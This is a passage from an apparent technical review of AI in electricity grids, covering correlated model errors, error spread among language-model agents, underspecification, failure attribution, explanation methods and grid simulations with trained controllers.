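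The 60 per cent is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If each were wrong on 10 per cent of questions, independently of the other, both would be wrong on 1 per cent, and they would give the same wrong answer on 0.6 per cent. These matching errors matter most when one model checks another, because the checker will accept the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason.

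Most of the models in that comparison are from 2024 or earlier. Ron and colleagues used much newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and still found shared mistakes. But all the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the entry test handled the million cases without a failure, so not every current model makes the geometry mistake.

### Errors among language-model agents

Researchers have also studied how errors spread through groups of language-model agents, usually by planting an error in one agent's output and following it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), for example, uses chains of two and three agents to record whether later agents keep, correct, alter or amplify a false statement.

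How agents are connected affects how often one agent's error changes the group's answer. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a test on 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The researchers instructed one agent to give a wrong answer and counted how often the group's final answer changed from right to wrong. They began with every agent connected to every other and removed links at random until only a chain was left. The fully connected group was the most vulnerable, and the chain reduced the effect by up to 19 per cent.

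Where an error starts can matter more than the number of links. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies groups in which a manager agent exchanges messages with several workers that do not contact each other directly. An error in the manager's output reaches every worker in one step, while a worker's error spreads only if the manager adopts it. The paper's mathematical model gives each agent a weight for how strongly an error starting there contributes to the early growth of a cascade. With one manager and nine workers, the manager's weight is three times that of each worker. In LangGraph, one of the two software frameworks tested, errors planted in the manager caused the whole system to fail every time.

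| Arrangement | Where the error starts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| All agents connected | One agent | Largest loss of correct answers |
| Chain | One agent | Loss up to 19% smaller |
| Manager and workers | Manager | Failure of the whole system in every LangGraph test |
| Manager and workers | A worker | Spreads only if the manager adopts it |

The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so the table does not rank a chain against a manager with workers.

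*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that errors spread because a language-model agent typically accepts a dubious figure and builds on it, whereas a human colleague might question it. The paper does not measure this effect, and it cannot fully explain the spread. If agents accepted everything, a planted error would do as much damage in a chain as in a fully connected group.

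*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes an approach closer to calculating loop gain. It measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines those responses along the links to predict the effect on the whole group. The prediction depends on the links, where the error enters, and which agent's output counts as the final answer, so a single resilience score for an arrangement would be misleading. Its benchmark covers ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks, all very different from processing the continuous signals of a power system.

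### From the laboratory to the island

The island's engineers could run a version of the captioning experiment without crowdworkers. They would replace each past demand forecast with the demand that the meters later recorded, rerun the scheduler, and check whether the schedule improved. If it got worse, the scheduler had probably adapted to the forecaster's usual errors. This test covers only direct input from the forecaster to the scheduler, because the recorded demand does not respond to the new schedule.

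On the island, a bad schedule at six o'clock can leave the batteries low at seven, although spare generation or an alert operator might absorb the error before then. Captioning has no such feedback, because describing one photograph does not alter the next. The captioning and car-detection systems both pass information in one direction, so an error goes through once and cannot return. A one-point loss in car detection therefore does not show what the loop gain would be if the output were fed back as input. Knight and Leveson's test cases were also separate from one another.

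The findings on redundancy probably transfer best. Like the radar programs, the island's detectors do the same job with the same input and can fail together without a feedback loop. The amount of overlap may not transfer, because the programs shared mistakes in geometry, whereas detectors trained on fault records would share the gaps in those records. The engineers would still have to measure it themselves, perhaps with simulated faults.

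California's outage review is the real control-room system most like the agent experiments, because its coordinating program triggers several specialised agents. The results for manager agents are a reason to check that program's output with particular care, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it goes wrong, because the experimenters planted the errors. If the agents made a mistake on 1 per cent of the roughly 700 new requests each day, and half of those mistakes reached the final recommendation, the reviewers would have three or four bad recommendations to catch daily.

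## Evidence on opacity: foreseeing and diagnosing failures

Engineers on a working grid rarely know where an error started, unlike the researchers who planted errors among language-model agents. Before installing a model, engineers have to foresee how it will behave in conditions its tests did not cover, and after a failure they have to trace the damage back to its cause. Opaque models make both jobs harder, but so do narrow tests and incomplete records. Experiments can partly separate the effects of these three factors.

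### Equal scores, different models

Developers usually accept a model if it scores well on held-out data, past examples not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such a score can guarantee little. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many different models with practically the same held-out score. The data are enough to rule out bad models but not to pick one of the good ones, so which model training produces depends on trivial choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting values.

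Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic with two adjustable values: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.2 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.6 and D is 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. However, the first version predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5 per cent.

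Large neural networks have the same problem, but with millions of values instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

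Low average accuracy on pixelated images is a familiar result of distribution shift. The spread in accuracy between copies is a separate problem, because a developer who has tested one copy doesn't know how the next will behave.

#### Kidney injury and the time of day

In the experiment most like grid forecasting, a network read the hospital records of patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs system and estimated, every six hours, their risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The full dataset covered 703,782 patients. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three network designs with five random seeds each. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that accounted for both missed cases and false alarms.

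Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples from patients who need closer watching. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it therefore hint at a patient's risk, but these hints depend on the hospital's routine and could disappear if that routine changed. To find out how much the networks relied on them, the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records. In a further version, they also removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury.

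Performance fell and the 15 scores spread further apart, especially with both changes. Two networks differed only in their seeds, but one was far more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Relying on the clock was therefore unnecessary for accuracy, but it did not lower the ordinary test score either.

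The island's demand forecaster could rely on the time of day in the same way. If vehicles have always charged at seven, the time predicts charging as well as any data about the vehicles would. Once a new scheduler moves charging to nine, a forecaster that relies on the time will be wrong, while another with the same test score may adapt.

### Acceptance tests in a chain

A held-out score measures a model's average performance on data like its training data. When models are chained, part of that data comes from the models upstream, so replacing one of them can invalidate earlier test results for every component downstream.

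This can happen even when the replacement is just as accurate as the old model. Suppose the island's demand will be 8 megawatts in each of the next four hours. One forecaster predicts 8.2 throughout, and another predicts 8.2, 7.8, 8.2 and 7.8. Both are off by 0.2 megawatts every hour, so they score the same on the usual accuracy measures. The first gives the scheduler a steady target, but the second makes it hold load back and release it in alternate hours. The fault detectors then receive current jumps that were rare when the engineers tested them.

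*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of disagreement with 19 neural forecasting designs on 11 public datasets. Models with nearly equal accuracy often produced substantially different forecasts, and some predicted changes in opposite directions. The models' disagreement about a forecast's course over time was largely unrelated to their disagreement at any single time ahead, so comparing them hour by hour would have missed much of the difference.

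The mathematical reason is that an accuracy score adds up all the errors regardless of where they occur. Albini and colleagues proved a limit on how far two equally accurate forecasts can differ at one point, and the limit rises as forecasts get longer. Extending a forecast from 6 hours to 24 doubles the limit if the score uses squared errors and quadruples it if the score uses absolute errors. Real models may differ by much less than this limit, but equal accuracy scores alone don't guarantee that they will.

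The uncertainty accumulates when engineers replace several components. Suppose one in five equally good versions of each model has a hidden weakness in heatwaves. If engineers retrain three models independently, the chance that none has the weakness is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. All three pass their ordinary tests whether or not they have the weakness.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which probe specific behaviour that an application needs and can expose weaknesses that somebody thought to look for. In their experiments, performance on one stress test often didn't predict performance on another well, so a forecasting model that handles simulated heatwaves may still fail in a simulated storm. Averaging many versions of a model doesn't reliably solve this, because the average includes the versions that behave badly in new conditions.

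### Symptoms far from their causes

Suppose the island's delayed chargers restart together at six in the evening, and a fault detector mistakes the jump in current for a fault and opens a breaker. The scheduler had delayed the chargers because the demand forecast was too high, an error caused by retraining the forecaster in the spring on readings from a faulty sensor. An investigator who starts with the breaker has to trace the failure back through three models to retraining that engineers did several months earlier.

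A failure can spread between components without raising an alarm. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts conventional programs, which report an error at the point where they fail, with language-model agents, which can fail silently and produce a wrong result later. A demand forecaster can also fail silently, since a forecast of 9 megawatts looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

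The records will also contain errors that didn't matter. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish the decisive error from errors that a later step corrected and from steps that only passed on an earlier error. On the island, the scheduler's plan for that evening was bad but was a reasonable response to the forecast. Changing the scheduler would leave the cause in place and might make the scheduler worse at handling correct forecasts.

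Testing each component alone may not reproduce the failure. If the engineers feed the detector the recorded current, it will report a fault again, but this won't explain why the current jumped. The forecaster could pass when tested alone. In the island's stable loop, feedback increased a steady error from 0.2 to 0.5 megawatts. The extra 0.3 megawatts appears only while the loop is running, so testing a single component on clean data will not reveal it.

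Retraining a model can destroy the evidence of why it failed. Once new parameter values overwrite the old ones, engineers can rerun the failed model only if someone kept a copy. Training again on the same data may not reproduce it, because an underspecified training process can produce a different model with the same score. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), an unreviewed preprint on AI in critical infrastructure, uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of understanding why a model behaves differently after an update. If the new forecaster handles the next hot evening well, the engineers may never learn whether they fixed the cause of the failure or only replaced the model in which it appeared.

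### Experiments on finding the responsible agent

Groups of language-model agents are useful for measuring how hard diagnosis is, because their messages leave a written record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in a dataset called Who&When. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, for example by searching the web and reading files.

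Three experts searched each record for the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours altogether, or 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their initial answers as uncertain and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to a language model, GPT-4o, using three procedures. It read the whole record at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the record that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole record at once was best for finding the responsible agent, and succeeded 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but succeeded only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for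 random guessing. On the longest records, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures almost always failed to find the exact step.

The results were more useful for less exact questions. On records from one carefully designed system, the procedure that read everything at once placed the error within five steps of its actual location in 43 per cent of cases. Every procedure correctly identified the agent most often responsible across all of that system's failures. An operator could use such a tool to decide which component needs work, even if it is unreliable on individual failures.

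#### Better records and newer models

Who&When records what each agent produced but not the inputs it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this omission made at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases impossible to diagnose reliably. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and input. It also includes a copy of the system that investigators can rerun.

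| Test | Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best procedure for each measure | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Complete records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete records nearly doubled step-level accuracy, while rerunning the system added only three percentage points. For these results, the investigating program had the right answer to the original question. Without that answer, accuracy with complete records was 26.1 per cent.

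The two benchmarks also use different rules for assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest error that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch that error and didn't. If the island's operator accepted a bad forecast it should have rejected, the forecaster would be at fault under the first rule and the operator under the second. Part of the disagreement about a cause may therefore be about responsibility, which data cannot settle.

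Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on Who&When. The models found the exact step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short records and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones. Judging by the scores, the test appears to have used only about half of the dataset, so the results are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, but the gain is too large to dismiss. Liao and colleagues also report a gain of 3 to 4 percentage points over the best earlier method when they traced how each error spread before identifying the cause.

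Zheng and colleagues found that a model's internal values can contain information that is missing from its answers. With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the best prompt located the step in 14 per cent of the short records. A simple classifier that read the network's internal values located it in 48 per cent. The classifier had to learn from labelled failures, though, so a grid operator would first have to diagnose a good number of failures by hand.

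All these agents acted one at a time, so the records show a clear order of events. On a grid, many devices act at once, and a cause such as a drifting sensor may leave no entry in the log. In other respects a grid should be easier to investigate, because the laws of electricity let engineers check some readings against others. The accuracies therefore can't be applied to a control room. Recording each component's inputs as well as its outputs would probably still help there, since an investigator needs to know whether an error began in a forecaster or in the data it received.

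### Do explanations help?

Many methods are meant to explain an opaque model's output after the fact. A common one scores each input by its influence on the result. For an image, these scores form a saliency map, which highlights the parts that supposedly mattered. An engineer could use similar scores to find out whether a strange demand forecast came from the weather data or the meter readings.

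Different methods can give different answers to this question. Suppose the island's forecaster uses only the higher of two temperature readings, 30.0 and 30.1 degrees. A method that measures the effect of tiny changes gives all the credit to the second sensor. Removing one reading at a time changes the forecast little, because the other reading is almost the same, so a method based on removal gives neither sensor much credit. A method that averages over the orders in which the readings could be added divides the credit almost equally. Each method is correct by its own definition of influence, but an engineer looking for a faulty sensor would get three different answers.

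Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. It proposes training models so that the explanations agree more often, but this would not ensure that they are correct.

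#### Sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a way to detect useless explanations in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A model's learned values determine what it does, so an explanation that helps with debugging must depend on them. The test replaces those values with random ones and checks whether the explanations change. If a saliency map hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. A related test trains a model on shuffled labels, so there is nothing real to learn, and compares its explanations with those from a model trained on the correct labels.

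The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that the maps produced by two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's values or its training data. These maps can highlight an object's outline convincingly even if the network has learned nothing about the object.

Later work qualifies this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the network's gradients unmodified, including DeepLift, did respond to randomised values. (A gradient measures how the output changes with a small change in an input or internal value.) According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the test result depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on constructed images that contained several objects, only one of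 which determined the correct label.

Passing these checks shows that an explanation depends on the model, but not that the explanation is right, and there is usually no known correct saliency map to compare it with. The experiments also used images and text, so an operator who wants to rely on such a method for demand forecasts would have to repeat the checks on the forecaster itself.

#### People who use explanations

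A correct explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews several experiments with non-experts. In one with 100 participants, longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. In another with 60 participants, meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the system performed. In a third with 25 participants, people understood a system better when it used fewer inputs and its errors followed a simpler pattern.

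These findings suggest that a bad explanation can be worse than none. They provide less evidence on whether a good explanation helps an experienced operator notice a wrong forecast in the few minutes before dispatch. Judging a system's overall performance is a different task from catching a particular error, and most participants in such experiments lack an operator's knowledge of what the answer should be.

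*Explainability Assistant* (2026) describes a conversational program that answers questions about models of energy consumption. In a small test, three experts compared it with an existing dashboard, and all preferred it on the main measures of usability. All three used the dashboard first, so they already knew the data and the tasks when they tried the assistant. The result is encouraging about convenience, but with so few people and a fixed order, the test can't show whether explanations help control-room staff catch errors.

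### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid opacity by building models that people can read, such as short decision trees. She warns that explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, goes further, expressing doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they cannot know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

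Underspecification gives this argument some support, because if many different models fit the data equally well, a simple one may be among them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), another paper that Rudin co-wrote, develops this idea. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, cites research that links a large set of equally good models to the existence of simple, accurate ones, particularly for tabular data. Demand forecasting often uses such data. Albini and colleagues likewise cite studies in which simple linear forecasters remain competitive with more complex neural networks.

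An operator may reasonably prefer an opaque forecasting model with small errors to a readable one with large errors, because the errors cause shortages. *The Black Box Problem* describes the usual form of this trade-off, in which simple models lack the capacity to handle images, language or complex sensor readings. This trade-off is plausible for a program that inspects photographs of insulators, but less so for a forecast based on temperature, time and recent demand. A model's good record is also reassuring only about the conditions in which it was measured, and the kidney experiment is a warning against relying on it in others.

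Readable models can be underspecified too. The epidemic model has only two adjustable values, and its forecasts still varied enormously. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data. The models performed similarly on British people in the test data, but their performance on a "non-British" group varied much more and was only weakly related to their British scores. With a readable model, a person can sometimes see what the data don't determine, which nobody can do by inspecting the millions of values in a neural network. For example, an epidemiologist can tell from the epidemic model's equations that early case counts don't determine D, and can estimate D from studies of patients.

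A more serious objection for cascades is that a system can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is readable. The island's unstable loop was the product of three simple ratios, none of them alarming alone. Roozbehani and colleagues modelled an electricity market with a few short equations, yet its prices could swing ever more widely. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of more than 1,600 agent records in which poor coordination and design flaws did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Replacing each opaque model with a readable one would not remove these problems, but it would make some of them easier to calculate in advance, because an engineer can work out the gain of a simple formula.

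Conventional software is also hard to diagnose. The alarm software that failed without its operators' knowledge in 2003 contained no trained model, and neither did the Texas dispatch program that sometimes ran on wrong data for more than six months. But opacity adds another difficulty. An engineer who finds the faulty line in an ordinary program can usually correct it without changing the rest. A neural network has no such line to correct, and retraining it to fix one error can change its behaviour elsewhere.

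The evidence therefore supports a limited version of Rudin's claim. For forecasts based on tables of data, an operator has good reason to try a readable model before accepting an opaque one, and little reason to trust an explanation method that nobody has checked on the model it is meant to explain. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that readable components would prevent cascades or make them easy to trace. To test that, researchers would have to build the same chain once from readable models and once from opaque ones, plant the same faults in both, and measure how often engineers found the cause. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. Apart from gains that depended on a better investigator, the largest measured improvement in diagnosis came from complete records, which an operator can keep with either kind of model.

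## Simulations of grids with several AI decision-makers

A simulated grid provides the complete records that a control room usually lacks, and researchers can run it with and without AI under otherwise identical conditions. But they have to decide beforehand what can go wrong. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid on which more and more companies use AI to make decisions. Wider use of AI helped up to a point, but beyond it the whole grid could shift into a worse state and stay there.

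### A game between generators and aggregators

The paper adapts a 2020 model by Wang and colleagues with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce. Load aggregators, companies that manage demand on behalf of many customers, choose how much demand to serve. Every player also pays a penalty when the grid's supply and demand don't match:

generator's payoff = −(cost of production) − λ × |mismatch|

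aggregator's payoff = benefit of consumption − λ × |mismatch|

λ is large, so every decision-maker has to take the mismatch into account. The grid's overall score, which the paper calls social welfare, is the sum of all the benefits minus all the costs and one mismatch penalty. The best scores in these simulations are close to zero, and bad ones reach minus several million.

Each run has 1,000 steps. At each step, the simulation randomly cuts some players off from the communication network and randomly picks one player to reconsider its action. If that player is still connected, it calculates the payoff of each available action, given what the others did last. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(Tu), where u is that action's payoff. A high T makes the best action very likely, while a low T makes the other actions more likely, though even a very bad action always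 has a tiny chance of being chosen.

Tapia and colleagues gave some of the players AI and tested four possible advantages of it separately.

| Advantage | Players with AI | Players without AI | Effect as adoption grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | Consider every possible action | Consider only actions close to their current one | Faster improvement, then drift to a worse state |
| Speed | Get more turns | Get fewer turns | No drift |
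| Reliability | Half as likely to lose their connection | Twice as likely to lose it | No drift |
| Better selection | Higher T | Lower T | No drift |

The simulations started with one AI adopter among the generators and one among the aggregators, and went up to about twelve of each, with 50 runs per setting. In other simulations, only one side used AI.

With one adopter of each kind, a wider choice raised the score slowly. With three of each, the score rose faster and mostly stayed high. (The paper's text attributes this result to six of each, but its figure labels show three.) With more adopters, the score rose faster still, but a growing number of runs then fell towards a stable state at about −4.5 million. When the researchers ran the original model for comparison, no run that reached this state left it.

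A two-player example shows how a grid can get stuck at a worse balance than it could reach. Suppose a generator and an aggregator are balanced at 40 megawatts, although 100 would be better for the grid as a whole. Each extra megawatt is worth 30 to the aggregator and costs the generator 10, and λ is 100. If both increased by 60 megawatts together, the grid's score would rise by 60 × 20, or 1,200. But if the aggregator alone takes one more megawatt, it gains 30 and incurs a penalty of 100, so it has no reason to. The generator has even less reason to move first, because an extra megawatt would cost it 10 on top of the penalty.

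Economists call the gap between such an outcome and the best possible one the price of anarchy. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to move several players at once could close this gap. They acknowledge that the stuck state may result from their starting conditions and settings.

A run leaves the good state when an operator makes a bad choice. An operator that can pick any action will occasionally pick one that pushes supply and demand far out of balance. The next operator may make a mistake of its own, or it may be unable to repair the damage, either because a generator can make up for only so much of an aggregator's mistake or because limits on its actions rule the repair out. According to the paper, operators without AI act as a buffer because they can adjust only a little at a time, so their mistakes are small and others can easily offset them.

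The researchers then confined the operators with AI to nearby actions as well. The drift disappeared, and the score settled at about −970,000. That is far better than −4.5 million, but about 60 times as far from zero as the average final scores with one or three adopters of each kind. Tapia and colleagues think a wider but still limited range of actions might work better.

### What the result depends on

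In the original model, which contains no AI, every player can consider every action. Tapia and colleagues kept this full range for operators with AI and gave the others a narrower one. When all operators adopt AI, the model is therefore the same as the original, which also drifted when they ran it. The instability was already present in the original model, and the cautious operators they added limited it. Anything else that widened every operator's choices would presumably have the same effect as AI.

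They also couldn't fully reproduce the original results. Wang and colleagues had found the stable low state but not the higher one near zero. If the higher state comes from a difference in code or settings, the fall from it does too.

The assumption that mistakes are random matters at least as much. Suppose an operator with AI has 100 possible actions, and each of the 99 poor ones is one ten-thousandth as likely as the best. It will choose a poor action on about 1 per cent of its turns. An operator with only four poor actions, each just as unlikely, will do so on 0.04 per cent. The operator with AI makes about 25 times as many mistakes only because it has more options, and its mistakes can be larger.

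Doubling T would square those odds, and the operator with 100 actions would then choose badly about once in a million turns. The paper tested better selection and wider choice only separately. The drift therefore comes from operators that see every option but judge no better than before, whereas a real trading or scheduling program might have both wider choice and better judgment. The operators in the speed test could also consider only nearby actions, so it can't show whether fast operators with a wide choice would be harmless.

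The simulation could also be too optimistic because players move one at a time and make random mistakes independently of each other. Real forecasting models can share weaknesses, so a heatwave could push many companies towards the same wrong action at once.

Lines in the model cannot overload or trip, so a physical cascade cannot occur. The players are separate companies that affect one another only through the balance of supply and demand, but a forecaster and a scheduler in one control room pass data directly. RAND released the paper without formal peer review, although anonymous reviewers for a 2024 conference in Tokyo commented on it. The paper describes its findings as suggestive.

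A later RAND article for general readers instead attributes the drift to confusion among the operators without AI, who supposedly struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The model includes no such confusion. Every player knows what the others did last and calculates its payoffs exactly, and the operators without AI steady the grid. The two explanations also lead to opposite policies. If confusion were the cause, giving every operator AI should prevent the drift, but in the simulations more runs drifted as adoption grew.

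### From a forecast to lost load

Simulations of forecasting and scheduling more closely resemble the layers inside a single control room. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty*, Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues (2026) studied the experimental microgrid at Politecnico di Milano, which has solar panels, a battery, vehicle chargers and a connection to the main grid. Two neural networks forecast the next day's demand and solar output, and an optimiser uses both forecasts to set the battery's schedule, which cannot change during the day. If demand exceeds the forecast, the microgrid has to import the difference from the main grid, and some customers lose power once the connection reaches its limit.

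The researchers compared networks trained in the usual way, to minimise forecast error, with networks trained to minimise the microgrid's operating cost. The networks trained on cost made larger forecast errors by the usual measures, but they cut costs by 3.78 per cent under normal conditions and by 30.6 per cent when the grid connection was tightly limited, and almost no customers lost power.

This can happen because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose demand will be 80 kilowatts and the connection can carry 50. If the forecast is 70, the optimiser schedules 20 from the battery, and the microgrid ends up 10 kilowatts short. If the forecast is 95, it schedules 45 from the battery and imports 35, so everyone has power, although the battery is used more than necessary. The second forecast is less accurate but leads to a better result. If the connection could carry 100 kilowatts,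 neither error would leave anyone without power.

Training the demand forecaster on cost also entangles it with one scheduler and battery. If its forecasts are biased high to suit them, any other program that uses those forecasts could make errors. The simulation has no feedback loop, because the battery's schedule doesn't change the demand data that the forecaster later receives.

More accurate forecasts still often reduce costs. In *Environment-Dependent Components Identification of Behind-the-Meter Resources via Inverse Optimization* (2025), a more accurate demand forecast cut the cost of real-time adjustments by 58.4 per cent and the total cost of dispatch by 17.6 per cent. Much of the saving came from plants no longer having to start or stop at short notice.

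Two modules can work badly together even with a perfect forecast. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) separates the decision about which plants to run from the decision about how much each should produce. In one comparison, a conventional optimiser chose the plants for 100 test cases, and two dispatch programs each set the plants' output. The program that considered one hour at a time left an average of 5.8 megawatt-hours of demand unserved per case and found a workable solution in only 80 cases. The program that looked four hours ahead left less than 0.01 megawatt-hours unserved and found a workable solution in all 100.

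The hour-by-hour program fails because some plants cannot raise their output quickly. Suppose demand over three hours is 100, 120 and 220 megawatts. A cheap, fast plant can supply up to 100 megawatts, and an expensive, slow one can raise its output by only 50 megawatts per hour. The hour-by-hour program uses the cheap plant first, so the slow plant produces 0, then 20, then at most 70 megawatts, and the grid is 50 megawatts short in the third hour. A program that looks ahead turns the cheap plant down early so that the slow one can run at 20, 70 and 120 megawatts, which meets demand in all three hours. The original schedule was sound only if the dispatcher looked ahead in this way.

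But looking ahead makes the dispatcher depend more on forecasts, and the unit commitment test assumed that the dispatcher knew the coming demand. *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026) added artificial forecast errors and compared look-ahead dispatch with a method that uses current demand and a ten-minute forecast. It measured the profit that plants give up by following their dispatch instructions. Plants gave up less under look-ahead dispatch when the errors were 1 per cent, but more when they were 3 per cent. This crossover may be specific to the study, which used a single-node grid and one pattern of error. Still, it shows that repairing the link between scheduler and dispatcher can expose the dispatcher to more of the forecaster's mistakes.

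### Controllers that share a network

Trained controllers can also disturb one another through the wires. Suppose two batteries on the island each correct the voltage where they connect by shifting it in the opposite direction by 1.2 times the error. Alone, either battery would soon correct its own error. But each correction also shifts the voltage at the other battery by 80 per cent as much. If both voltages start 2 volts too high, the error at each battery goes to −2.3 volts, then 2.7, and keeps growing. It would shrink if each battery corrected by less than about 1.1 times the error.

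Several designs include such a cap, which limits the loop gain. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) trained separate neural controllers across a local network using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Controllers with a cap on how steeply they could respond outperformed those without one. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025), Yuan, Feng and colleagues showed that controllers that exchange data can work with looser constraints, and tested their design on a simulated campus microgrid. For frequency control, *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning only to choose among controllers from a class proven to be stable.

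These designs account for interaction, but none of the three papers reports two trained controllers that each worked alone but failed when combined. The poorer performance of the uncapped controllers in 2021 comes closest, though it is not the same as instability. By contrast, in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), a group of trained controllers stabilised the grid after a simulated fault that was not in their training. One baseline controller failed in every trial. Another always succeeded, but it took 43 seconds on average and needed data from the whole grid.

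A controller can also meet its own objective while making the grid harder for others to manage. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) compared agents trained only to keep equipment within its limits with agents also trained to keep the grid stable. The agents trained only on equipment limits left the grid with markedly weaker damping, so oscillations would take longer to die away.

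Some simulators would hide such effects. The simulator in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) balances supply and demand automatically, which kept the frequency close to 60 cycles per second whichever controller was used. The study therefore couldn't compare how quickly its controllers settled a disturbance, and the frequency might have stayed just as steady with two controllers working against each other.

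### Trained controllers that stop cascades

Other simulations give a more favourable picture, in which a trained model stops a physical cascade or makes it smaller.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025) simulated grids that suffer several disruptions in a row, as in an earthquake with aftershocks. Their agent sets the output of every generator after each disruption. In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained agents to disconnect selected lines to redirect power. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) trained a model to predict how a cascade would develop after each possible remedy, and a controller then picked the safest remedy.

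| Study | Measure | No control | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 14 nodes | Runs won | Not given | 95.5% | 93.3% with all generators at full power |
| Meng and colleagues, 118 nodes | Runs won | Not given | 97.8% | 97.0% with all generators at half power |
| Sami and colleagues, 39 nodes | Lines lost or switched off | 19.2 | 16.2 | 25.6 with a conventional switching rule |
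| Liu and Tian | Runs with a cascade | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% with the simulator as reference |

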